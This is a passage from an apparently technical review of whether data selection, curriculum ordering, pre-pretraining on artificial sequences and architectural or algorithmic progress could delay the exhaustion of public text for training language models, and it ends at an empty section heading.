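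Mohri and colleagues also tested deliberately bad text. They shuffled the words within extra web pages and added those pages to the pool. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the original pool alone. A shuffled page still shows which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

This is the fairest test of selection on a fixed pool, because both sides could repeat their text and both had tuned weight decay. It suggests that strict filtering eventually wastes text, but only with enormous compute. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240-trillion-token pool could overtake its RefinedWeb subset at about $10^{30}$ operations. They extrapolate from experiments on pools of at most 10 billion tokens, which are at least 24,000 times smaller.

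### The quality discount already in the forecast

The exhaustion forecast does not include a separate adjustment for data selection. Villalobos and colleagues list selection among the ways to continue after public text runs out, but do not find it very promising because the gains "tend to be modest". They note that in Marion and colleagues' experiments, pruning helped less than tripling the dataset, and that D4 helped about as much as having 20% more data.

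Later work mostly supports Villalobos and colleagues. The gains from selecting within a fixed pool are small, at roughly 10%. Fang and colleagues report a stronger result, but their baseline was trained on its text only once. Mohri and colleagues found that the advantage of filtering disappears with enough compute. Villalobos and colleagues also argue that selection can help only to the extent that some text does harm. If bad text harms large models as little as Mohri and colleagues found, removing it will help little.

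The same finding complicates the forecast's quality adjustment, which keeps only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text. As with repetition, multiplying the effective stock by a gain measured against raw web text would count the same improvement twice. Only gains over already well-filtered text can be applied, such as those in the tests by Marion and colleagues and by Tirumala and colleagues.

The low end of the range is also doubtful. Villalobos and colleagues say that Marion and colleagues first filtered a web crawl down to 20% of its size and then pruned half of the remainder, leaving 10%. But Marion and colleagues describe the first step as random downsampling to save compute. The discarded 80% was no worse than the text they kept, so the result is no evidence that only a tenth of web text is usable. Their best-known result also comes from models with 124 million parameters, and filtering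 helps models of that size more than it helps large ones.

The assumed usable share of web text matters much more than any measured gain from selection. Raising it from 10% to 40% quadruples the stock and delays exhaustion by about 1.6 years at the forecast's growth rate. Compared with the central estimate of 20%, a 40% share would add about 0.8 years, and counting all web text as fully usable would add about 1.8 years. The last figure is an upper limit because a model would learn less per token from most of the extra text.

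Compute also limits how soon developers could use the extra text. In the forecast, the largest run uses about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations when it exhausts the stock, a twentieth of the level at which Mohri and colleagues expect raw text to outperform filtered text. If compute grows fourfold a year, reaching that level would take about two more years. A filter somewhat looser than RefinedWeb's could become useful earlier, but nobody has measured how much text it would add at that scale.

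## Changing the order of the examples

Unlike selection, curriculum learning keeps the same training text and changes only its order. Developers normally shuffle their training text, whereas a curriculum traditionally moves from easy examples to harder ones. Many recent studies instead use the term for an order that starts with low-quality text and ends with the best. Reordering takes almost no extra compute, so even a small gain would be worthwhile.

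### What a curriculum requires

A curriculum needs a way to score difficulty. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) compared six scores, including document length, readability and vocabulary variety. Such scores can fail to separate hard text from bad text. A passage with very high perplexity, for example, might be advanced physics or a garbled web page.

A curriculum also needs a pacing rule, which sets how quickly the text gets harder. Zhang and colleagues sorted their text into ten groups by difficulty. Linear pacing draws the same number of tokens from each group in turn. Quadratic pacing draws about a quarter of its tokens from the hardest group and less than 1% from the easiest, so it changes the mixture of text as well as the order. Part of any gain may therefore come from selecting harder text.

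A fair test compares a model trained on ordered examples with one trained on the same text in random order, with the second model's settings tuned for random order. Suppose both train on 10 billion tokens, and the ordered model reaches the other's final loss after 6 billion, but both end with the same loss. Stopping early would save 40% of the compute, but a developer who was short of text would train to the end, where the order made no difference. Ordering postpones the exhaustion of text only if it lowers the final loss reached with the same unique text.

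### Early results and the BabyLM competition

Campos (2021), in *Curriculum learning for language modeling*, trained ELMo, an early language model, on two sets of Wikipedia articles with 2.5 million and 104 million tokens. At each step, he drew examples at random from those below a difficulty limit, which rose during training. He tried six measures of difficulty, such as sentence length and word rarity, and found no compelling evidence that ordering the examples by any of them helped.

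The experiment was a poor test of curricula, however. On the smaller set, ordinary shuffled training reached a perplexity of 151, while the new sampling program with no difficulty limit reached 770. The sampling alone raised perplexity so much that it could have hidden any effect of the order. On GLUE, a set of language tests, the best curricula scored 0.63 and ordinary training scored 0.59, but the sampling program without a curriculum scored 0.62. On the larger set, ordinary training scored highest.

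The BabyLM Challenge produced many more attempts. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, held in 2023, which based its word limits on how much language children hear. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so the Strict track's limit of 100 million words is more than a child hears by age 12. The Strict-Small track allowed 10 million. More than half of the text was transcribed or scripted speech, and the rest included children's books and Wikipedia. A third track, Loose, also allowed material other than text, such as images and music.

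Of the 31 teams, 13 tried a curriculum, which made it the most popular approach. They sorted text by word frequency, sentence length, grammatical complexity and several other measures, and most found no consistent improvement. One entry, CLIMB, tested many kinds of curriculum systematically and won a prize for its negative result. Warstadt and colleagues also count the winner of the Loose track among the curriculum entries, but it probably succeeded more because of how it made new training examples. It joined chunks of text from different contexts in 40 different ways, which worked better than 40 ordinary epochs.

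Repetition mattered much more than order. The 2023 rules allowed unlimited epochs, and the model that won both text-only tracks trained for over 450 epochs on the larger set and over 2,000 on the smaller one. The organizers later limited training to 10 epochs but still don't limit compute, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

Curricula sometimes help at this scale. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that a curriculum raised one small model's average on language-understanding tests from 59.70 to 60.99, enough to win that track.

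### Faster progress in larger models

Zhang and colleagues trained over 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Their best-known result is that curricula reached the random-order model's best score in 18% to 45% fewer steps, though the 45% figure is for reaching 99.5% of that score.

The evidence on ordering mostly shows faster learning. When 0.5-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens in strict order of difficulty, most of them outperformed the random-order baseline for about the first 4 billion tokens, and then the gap narrowed. The researchers also shuffled the text that some of the ordered models had trained on before reaching their best score, and trained new models on it. The new models did better than the random-order baseline but worse than the ordered models, so part of the speed-up came from which text the models trained on first.

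A two-phase experiment is more relevant to exhaustion. One model read 10 billion tokens in order of vocabulary variety, then 10 billion more in random order. The baseline read the same 20 billion tokens in random order. The two-phase model finished with 2.6% higher accuracy. Starting the second phase from the best checkpoint of the first, instead of the last, raised the gain to 3.5%. In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, the gain was about 3.1%.

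After training on all 20 billion tokens, the baseline still scored no higher than the ordered model had after its first 10 billion. This implies a data-efficiency multiplier of more than 2, but the figure is unreliable for the same reason as in Maini and colleagues' rephrasing result: the baseline's average score had stopped rising. The researchers also kept the learning rate fixed throughout, which usually prevents a model trained in random order from reaching its best performance.

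### How the learning rate can cancel the benefit

Developers usually lower the learning rate, which scales every update to the weights, almost to zero by the end of training so that the weights can settle. A curriculum that puts the best text last therefore presents it when the model can learn very little from it.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested this with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. They sorted the text from lowest to highest quality using the dataset's classifier scores. The learning rate fell from a peak of 0.003 to 0.00001, so a passage at the end moved the weights about 300 times less than it would have at the peak.

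With a constant learning rate, training on sorted text gave a clearly lower validation loss than training in random order. Most of that advantage disappeared when the rate decayed towards zero, and a longer or steeper decay removed more of it. The constant-rate comparison exaggerates the value of sorting because random-order training does better when the rate decays.

Their remedy is to keep the learning rate high and average the weights of the last six saved checkpoints. Averaging cancels much of the random movement between checkpoints, as a falling learning rate would, but lets the last passages have their full effect. The table shows average scores on eight tests.

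| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually throughout training | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Stays constant, then falls almost to zero | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Stays constant, with the last six checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The fair comparison is between the best results in each column, which differ by only 0.39 points. Given the number of questions in the eight tests, each average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so this gain could easily be noise.

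The gain was larger when the researchers used a mixture of ordinary and high-quality text. The baseline already saved the high-quality text for a final phase, with random order within each phase. Sorting the text and averaging checkpoints raised the average score by 1.20 points, from 47.49 to 48.69. Also letting the learning rate fall moderately, to about a third of its peak, increased the gain to 1.68 points. This is better evidence that order can improve the final model, but the gain can't be converted into a multiplier without a baseline curve.

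Developers have begun to use the method. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model whose training combines sorted text, a constant learning rate late in training and the averaging of six checkpoints.

### Saving the best text for a final phase

Many developers already use a simple curriculum, training first on broad web text and then, in a phase called mid-training, on a smaller set rich in mathematics, code or other carefully chosen material. Luo and colleagues list OLMo 2, Phi-4 and LongCat-Flash among the models trained this way. Researchers should therefore compare a new schedule with this practice, because a comparison with fully shuffled text would include gains that developers already get from mid-training.

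*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) examines when to introduce the special text during training. In the main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on a second phase of 21 billion tokens that included some mathematical text. If a tenth of the second phase is maths, the developer can make the last tenth of the phase pure maths, or make the last fifth half maths and half web text. Both schedules use the same maths tokens and the same compute.

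Introducing the maths earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower loss on maths when the learning rate fell throughout the phase, but a pure maths ending was better when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the maths arrived and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, it was best to lower the rate over the last 10% to 40% of the time after the maths text first appeared.

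These losses are for maths text only. With the 10% maths budget, concentrating the maths at the end of training made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text under both learning-rate schedules. The experiments therefore show how to get more from scarce specialised text, but not that a model needs less text overall.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also supports the point about timing. Raising the share of curated text in the last 10% of training gave the best benchmark score when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling throughout.

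The very end of training may also be the wrong place for the best text. *Straight to Zero* (2025) ran finished models on their own training batches in the original order. When the learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of training, the loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end, which suggests that those batches had the most lasting effect. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested this idea by inserting the same high-quality text into a different tenth of each training run. Validation loss was best when the text went where a finished model's loss on its own training batches was lowest.

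### Training on formal languages first

A different kind of curriculum, which researchers call pre-pretraining, begins with artificial sequences that contain no human language. A computer can generate these without limit, so any benefit from them would reduce the amount of human text that training needs.

One kind of sequence consists of nested brackets, such as ([()][]), in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. To predict the closing brackets, the model has to keep track of earlier symbols, as a reader has to remember the subject of a long sentence. Another kind comes from neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a hidden rule. The model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids.

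In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) first reproduced an earlier success. They trained a 400-million-parameter model on about 9 billion tokens of web text, and starting with 164 million tokens from cellular automata lowered its perplexity by 5.4%. This equals a drop in loss of about 0.056, nearly twice what masking achieved in Xu and colleagues' largest models. But changing the random starting values of the model's token representations improved the baseline by 9.0%, after which the cellular-automaton data no longer helped. As with diffusion, most of the apparent gain came from a weak baseline.

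They then compared the methods at equal compute in three settings:

| Setting | Natural text | Model size | Result of using some compute on artificial sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce text | 100 million unique tokens, repeated | Tuned for each method | Higher loss than using all the compute on natural text |
| Plentiful text | No shortage, at three compute budgets | Tuned for each method and budget | No significant improvement in loss |
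| Small model, long training | About 50 billion tokens | Fixed at 881 million parameters | No improvement in loss |

The scarce-text result is the most relevant to the exhaustion of public text, but it covers only mild repetition. The best models had 561 to 708 million parameters, so the budget of $10^{18}$ operations allowed only about three passes over 100 million tokens. Repeated text is still almost as good as fresh text at that point, so the artificial sequences were compared with repetition at its most useful. The experiment doesn't show whether artificial sequences would help a developer who had already repeated the text as many times as was useful.

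Stern and colleagues found a benefit when they used extra compute for the artificial sequences. With 50 million or 100 million tokens of natural text, a 336-million-parameter model had a lower loss than even a well-tuned baseline. The advantage had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. Since the largest training sets contain trillions of tokens, this result gives no reason to expect public text to run out later.

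The models also forgot what they had learned. Their error on the artificial sequences began to rise as soon as training switched to natural text. The same happened when the first phase used computer code, although code shares many words with ordinary text. Including 5% artificial sequences or code in every batch prevented this forgetting, but it did not reliably improve the models' predictions of natural text.

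## Comparing gains in data efficiency with gains in compute efficiency

A curriculum that reaches the same loss in fewer steps saves compute, and so does most of what people call algorithmic progress. Researchers have estimated these compute savings over more than a decade, but their figures don't measure the rate of progress in data efficiency, as the Chinchilla loss formula shows.

### Separating the two kinds of efficiency

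Suppose a new method makes each parameter as useful as $p$ ordinary parameters and each token as useful as $m$ ordinary tokens. The formula becomes

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(pN)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(mD)^{\beta}}$$

Here $m$ is the data-efficiency multiplier, at least for text that the model reads only once.

If the old method reaches some loss with $N_0$ parameters and $D_0$ tokens, the new one reaches it with $N_0/p$ parameters and $D_0/m$ tokens. The compute it needs is

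$$C = 6 \times \frac{N_0}{p} \times \frac{D_0}{m} = \frac{6N_0D_0}{pm}$$

The new method needs $1/(pm)$ as much compute and $1/m$ as much text. If compute efficiency improves by a factor of 4, then $pm = 4$, but the method might need a quarter of the text, half of it, or as much as before.

Developers rarely stop at the old loss, however. They usually spend the same budget or a larger one on a better model. For a budget $C$, the new method works like the old one with a budget of $pmC$, and the best number of tokens is

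$$D^{*} \propto \frac{C^{0.49}\,p^{0.49}}{m^{0.51}}$$

With the corrected constants, the exponents are $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. A gain in data efficiency divides the demand for text by about the square root of the gain. A gain in parameter efficiency multiplies the demand by about the square root of the gain, because the developer uses part of the saved compute to train on more text. The table shows three methods that each improve compute efficiency by a factor of 4 over the old method.

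| $p$ | $m$ | Compute for the same loss | Tokens for the same loss | Best number of tokens for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Forecasts depend heavily on how efficiency gains are split between $p$ and $m$. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves 2.5 times a year, the optimal amount of training text grows about 3.1 times a year when all the improvement is in $p$, but only 1.2 times when it is all in $m$. With an even split, it grows 1.9 times a year, about as fast as it would with no improvement in efficiency.

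To isolate $m$, a researcher can hold the unique text fixed and let each method use as large a model as it likes. As $N$ grows, the term containing $p$ disappears, and any remaining difference in loss comes from $m$. Kim and colleagues' limits for very large models are an approximate version of this test. (The formula is only a rough guide there, because it was not designed for repeated text.)

### The estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year

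Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula of this kind to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each with a known publication date, parameter count and training-set size. They took most of the results from published papers and measured performance by perplexity on three standard text collections (two from Wikipedia, plus the Penn Treebank).

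They assumed that $p$ and $m$ each grow exponentially over time, and their growth rates add up to that of compute efficiency. In their preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is 0.43 orders of magnitude a year (0.25 to 0.80), which matches the rate of about 0.4 that Villalobos and colleagues cite.

On the central estimates, nearly all of this seems to have been data efficiency. Dividing each yearly coefficient by the matching scaling exponent gives growth of about 6% a year in $p$ and 2.5 times a year in $m$. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to another among four causes. A Shapley value averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, they attributed 16.8% of the improvement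 to data efficiency, 2.1% to parameter efficiency, and the rest to larger models and training sets.

These splits are too fragile to use, for several reasons:

- Neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own. When the researchers refitted the formula to resampled data, a higher estimate for one usually came with a lower estimate for the other, so only the total was stable.
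- Dropping either kind of progress hardly affects the fit. In tests on models left out of the fitting, the mean squared error was 0.0486 with both kinds, 0.0487 with only data efficiency improving, and 0.0492 with only parameter efficiency improving. With no progress of either kind, it was about 0.063.
- The split changes when $D$ counts processed tokens instead of the size of the training set. The central coefficients then imply that data efficiency improved about 23 times a year while parameter efficiency fell by 40% a year, which is not believable.

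Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, later gave the same warning in an essay for Epoch AI. With small changes to the fitting procedure, most of the estimated gain sometimes came from parameters instead of data, and he called the result "pretty weak evidence".

Even a precise estimate of $m$ would mix better use of text with better text, which Ho and colleagues say their method can't distinguish.

The total rate is uncertain too. The Epoch AI essay, using updated data, gives a central estimate of 3 times a year with a wider interval of 1.5 to 64. It also describes Parker Whitfill's objection that the fit assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given date. If developers with more compute also have better methods, true progress could be as much as nine times slower.

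### Gains that grow with compute

The estimate by Ho and colleagues, extrapolated over the period, implies a gain of about 22,000 times. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the gain. Their experiments used small models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, trained on C4.

The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can directly access any earlier token in its window. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. An earlier version of the paper, which the Epoch AI essay quotes, gave 6.3 times at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$.

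The gap widens because the two losses fall at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues found that reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.093}$ for the Transformer and $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal makes the compute-efficiency gain proportional to

$$C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} = C^{0.28}$$

where $C$ is the LSTM's compute. The gain therefore grows about 1.9 times with every tenfold increase in that compute, even if nobody invents anything new.

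Their full account of progress up to 2023 multiplies three parts:

| Change | Estimated compute-efficiency gain in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 |
| Rebalancing parameters and tokens, as Chinchilla did | 3.7 |
| All other changes that they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The total is extrapolated from runs thousands of times smaller. It ranges from 485 to about 36,000 when the difference between the two exponents is varied by up to a quarter in either direction.

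None of the three gains is a measured saving in text. In the scaling runs, both the LSTMs and the Transformers trained on up to 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of text grew with model size. If the reduction in compute came equally from fewer parameters and fewer tokens, a 29-fold gain would mean 5.4 times less text. The reduction could also have come entirely from fewer parameters, with no saving in text.

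Rebalancing model size and training data saved compute but required more text, so counting it as a data saving in a forecast would be a mistake. Before Chinchilla, many developers followed a 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues, which put most extra compute into larger models. At the 2023 compute level of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, that rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. With the original Chinchilla constants, which Gundlach and colleagues use, the best allocation reaches the same loss with 3.7 times less compute but needs about 180 billion tokens, more than four times as much text. With the corrected constants, it needs 2.4 times less compute and 3.2 times as much text.

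The remaining factor of 2.6 combines a published estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, described below, with 1.33 for four other changes to the Transformer and its training. Separate tests of those four changes had suggested a combined gain of 3.55. Similarly, the individual gains from the LSTM to the modern Transformer multiply to 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Multiplying gains measured one at a time would probably overstate a data-efficiency multiplier too, since several methods may correct the same weakness.

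When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the method. The developer's efficiency improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but does not improve compared with ordinary Transformers. Forecasters need the comparison with ordinary Transformers, because today's largest runs already use Transformers.

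### Better methods or better text

In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers separated improvements in models from improvements in text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes, which included the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a web crawl.

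They combined recipes with corpora and trained models on budgets of up to $10^{19}$ operations, choosing the best model size for each combination. Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, switching from the oldest recipe to the newest raised scores as much as multiplying compute by 3.7, and switching from the oldest corpus to the newest raised them as much as multiplying it by 12.0.

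The two figures should not be multiplied. Their product is 44, but the researchers measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over six years. This fits poorly with their conclusion that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. They based that conclusion on benchmark scores, where adding a model effect to a corpus effect explained 88% of the variation, but this does not necessarily mean that the gains multiply when measured in compute.

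The factor of 12 is also a poor guide to how long the supply of text will last. Most of the corpora are selections from the same web crawl, so the improvement comes from choosing pages more carefully from a finite stock. This may not make the stock last longer, for the reasons given in the section on selection. No model in the experiment had to repeat text, because a budget of $10^{19}$ operations at 20 tokens per parameter calls for about 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion. The experiment therefore did not test which recipe gets the most from a limited supply.

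The researchers expect data quality to matter less for larger models. They also argue that compute savings understate the value of better training recipes, many of which matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable. The size of the gains also depends on the benchmarks used. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 corpus that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, scored worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English prose.

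The estimates have technical weaknesses too. The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate, trained each combination in the full grid only once, and had to extrapolate the multipliers for the Pile and for one recipe. The finding that better corpora mattered more than better recipes is plausible for small models, but the ratio of 3.2 between their effects is rough.

### Larger models on the same text

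Experiments that hold the unique text fixed and change only the model give the cleanest evidence on architecture. The simplest change is to make the model larger. On Kim and colleagues' fitted curve for 200 million tokens and strong regularization, increasing the model from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss from about 3.78 to 3.46. Based on their loss floor and exponent, this reduction is equivalent to training on about 2.2 times as much text.

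A larger model therefore needs less text, but this isn't evidence of progress, because the larger model uses more compute. Parameter efficiency can contribute little once text is the main constraint. In the formula, doubling $p$ has the same effect on loss as doubling $N$, and on the same curve even an infinitely large model would be worth only about 10% more text than the one with 1.4 billion parameters. No improvement in $p$ could therefore be worth more than that to a developer who already had the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

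The number of epochs complicates these comparisons. Like Kim and colleagues, Chai and Xiong find that larger models should train for fewer epochs on the same unique text. Someone who trained a small and a large model for the same number of epochs could easily mistake the effect of a badly chosen epoch count for a difference in data efficiency.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports a similar benefit from size when only part of the text is scarce. The models were trained on a small amount of text in a target language or subject, mixed with plentiful general text. Larger models learned more from the scarce text, and mixing in general text meant the scarce text could be repeated much more before the models overfitted. This helps a developer who is short of text in one language, such as Georgian, but a developer who has used up all public text has no plentiful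 supply left to mix in.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so it uses a small share of its parameters for each token. With the same total number of parameters and the same compute, it can process more tokens than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. This compute saving therefore probably increases the demand for text.

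*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) tests whether repetition can meet that extra demand. The mixture-of-experts models still outperformed dense models when trained repeatedly on a smaller fixed set of text, and the repetition reduced their performance only slightly. More unique text still helped, with 3-billion-parameter models doing consistently better on 114 billion unique tokens than on 65 billion.

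*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), by contrast, finds that when text is scarcer, mixtures-of-experts "overfit more to repeated data", in the words of its subtitle. The experiments repeat fixed sets of unique tokens, shuffled between epochs, and draw at most 1.6 billion tokens from each of their main sources. This finding is compatible with the first result, which concerns a much larger training set. Together, the two results suggest that mixture-of-experts models keep their advantage when developers repeat text lightly and may lose it when text is very scarce. Neither result supports a data-efficiency multiplier above 1 for the architecture.

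### Looped models

q0 uses a looped Transformer, which passes each token through the same layers more than once. This adds computation without adding parameters. Other studies have tested looping by itself.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that looped models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters reach a given number of bits per byte with fewer training tokens than ordinary models. Two-loop models trained on 80 tokens per parameter also needed less compute to reach a given score than ordinary models trained on 160. Since two loops roughly double the computation per token, the looped models must have used at most about half as much text. Four loops gave a lower loss but less improvement for the extra compute.

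Parameter efficiency alone could produce this apparent data-efficiency multiplier of 2. At 160 tokens per parameter, a model has been trained on far more text than is compute-optimal, and its size limits its loss more than the amount of text does. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens would reach the same loss with 80 billion tokens if each parameter became 1.5 times as useful, with no change in $m$. A developer could save the same amount of text by training an ordinary model 1.5 times as large.

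The saving in text still helps someone who needs a small model to save storage. It would be less useful to a developer training the largest possible model, who can already use more parameters to make up for having less text. The decisive test would be to train looped and ordinary models on the same limited text, tuning the size, weight decay and number of epochs for each.

*Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives another reason to think that looping mainly makes better use of parameters. It compares a looped model of 136 million parameters with an ordinary one of about 240 million. After training on 100 billion tokens, or about 400 for each of the ordinary model's parameters, the plain looped model did worse than the ordinary one, while the paper's modified version remained competitive. With that much text, the loss depends mostly on the size of the model, and looping could not fully make up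 for having fewer parameters.

The direct evidence is even weaker for the change from the LSTM to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues varied text and model size together. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, the Transformer lowers reducible loss by 4.6%, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute. However, the Transformer term multiplies the whole loss, so the fit cannot separate $p$ from $m$. Ho and colleagues also cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scale. A fair comparison would train both on the same limited text with modern regularization, but neither study did this.

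### How much of past progress was data efficiency

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. According to the Epoch AI essay, his evidence is that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do, and that they spend billions of dollars on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue.

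According to the essay, the strongest part of the argument is the case for synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the original training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, just as token counts for rewritten text often exclude the training of the model that rewrote it. Progress still appears rapid in some estimates meant to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

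Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that better data could explain only a limited part of the progress measured by loss. The 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues is only 6.5 times their total, and data selection is one of several possible explanations for that gap. But both studies measure loss on general text. A corpus full of worked exam questions could greatly improve benchmark scores without lowering that loss, so Millidge could be right about benchmark scores even if data explains little of the progress measured by loss.

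In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the Transformer was a major advance, and that later improvements to the learning algorithm have probably added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. In his view, the estimate of an eight-month halving time mostly reflects the growing benefit of switching from LSTMs to Transformers. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the method would show a tenfold improvement even if the algorithm had not changed between those years.

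As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, the codebase behind the Slowrun reference curve. Seven years after GPT-2, a model trained with nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about 1/600 of the cost. He suggests that this saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the hardware, and 8 from better text. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account was possible and did not measure them separately. He also says that he wrote the piece quickly and is not an expert.

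The main objection to explaining progress by scale is that recent models have continued to improve while training compute grew little, as Anson Ho notes. Better data explains this more easily than the growing benefit of an old invention does. Ho thinks both explanations are important and doubts that either fully accounts for the measured rate of progress.

Neither side of this debate measures how much text a fixed corpus can replace, but the figures put a rough ceiling on $m$. Since $pm$ is the compute-efficiency gain, $m$ cannot exceed it unless parameter efficiency fell. The table applies this ceiling to changes in method. Where the sources allow, it leaves out better corpora, mixture-of-experts models and the one-time change to the Transformer.

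| Evidence | Compute-efficiency gain from methods | Ceiling on data efficiency, in orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, four changes since 2017 | 1.33 from fitted curves, 2.7 from individual runs | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| September 2026 experiment, recipes from 2019 to 2025 | 3.7 | 0.09 |
| Byrnes, since 2018 | less than 10 | about 0.11 |

On these figures, at most about a quarter of the 0.43 orders of magnitude a year could be data efficiency from better methods. If $p$ and $m$ improved equally, the share would be closer to an eighth, and the evidence doesn't rule out zero. The first two ceilings come from small models and could be too low if the gains grow with compute. The third is an informed guess.

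The past rate may also be a poor guide to what developers could achieve if they tried to save data. While fresh text was plentiful, they had little reason to use methods that save it, and these histories don't include the strong weight decay and ensembles that Kim and colleagues tested in 2025. A forecaster should therefore start from multipliers that researchers measured on fixed text, rather than convert the historical rate of compute savings into a data saving.

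## Testing whether a small-scale gain holds at large scale

Researchers measured the largest of those multipliers on very small training sets. The q0 method's multiplier of 12 comes from 100 million unique tokens, and Kim and colleagues estimated multipliers of about 5 on 200 million to 1.6 billion. Frontier developers train on tens of trillions. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 9,400 times Kim and colleagues' largest training set, while their experiments cover only an eightfold range.

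### Weak baselines and changes that don't transfer

Many gains disappear when someone else tries to reproduce them, even at the same scale. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and compared them with a standard model of 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve the model. Most of those that helped were minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in that same codebase.

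Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, so some changes may have failed for lack of tuning. They checked this for one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. The best configuration lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard model had reached 2.182 without special tuning.

A badly trained baseline makes a new method look better than it is. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested six methods that were supposed to speed up training. If a new method finishes its steps sooner and researchers compare the models at that point, the baseline still has a high learning rate and has not reached its best performance. Kaddour and colleagues gave every method the same amount of time and set each learning-rate schedule to end when that time ran out. After 24 hours, they found that none of the six improved overall performance on downstream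 tasks.

A single poorly tuned setting in the baseline can account for the whole gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) started with a GPT-3 training recipe that many optimizer papers had used as their baseline. Tuning only its learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, the same speedup that several of those papers had claimed for new optimizers.

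### Gains that shrink or reverse

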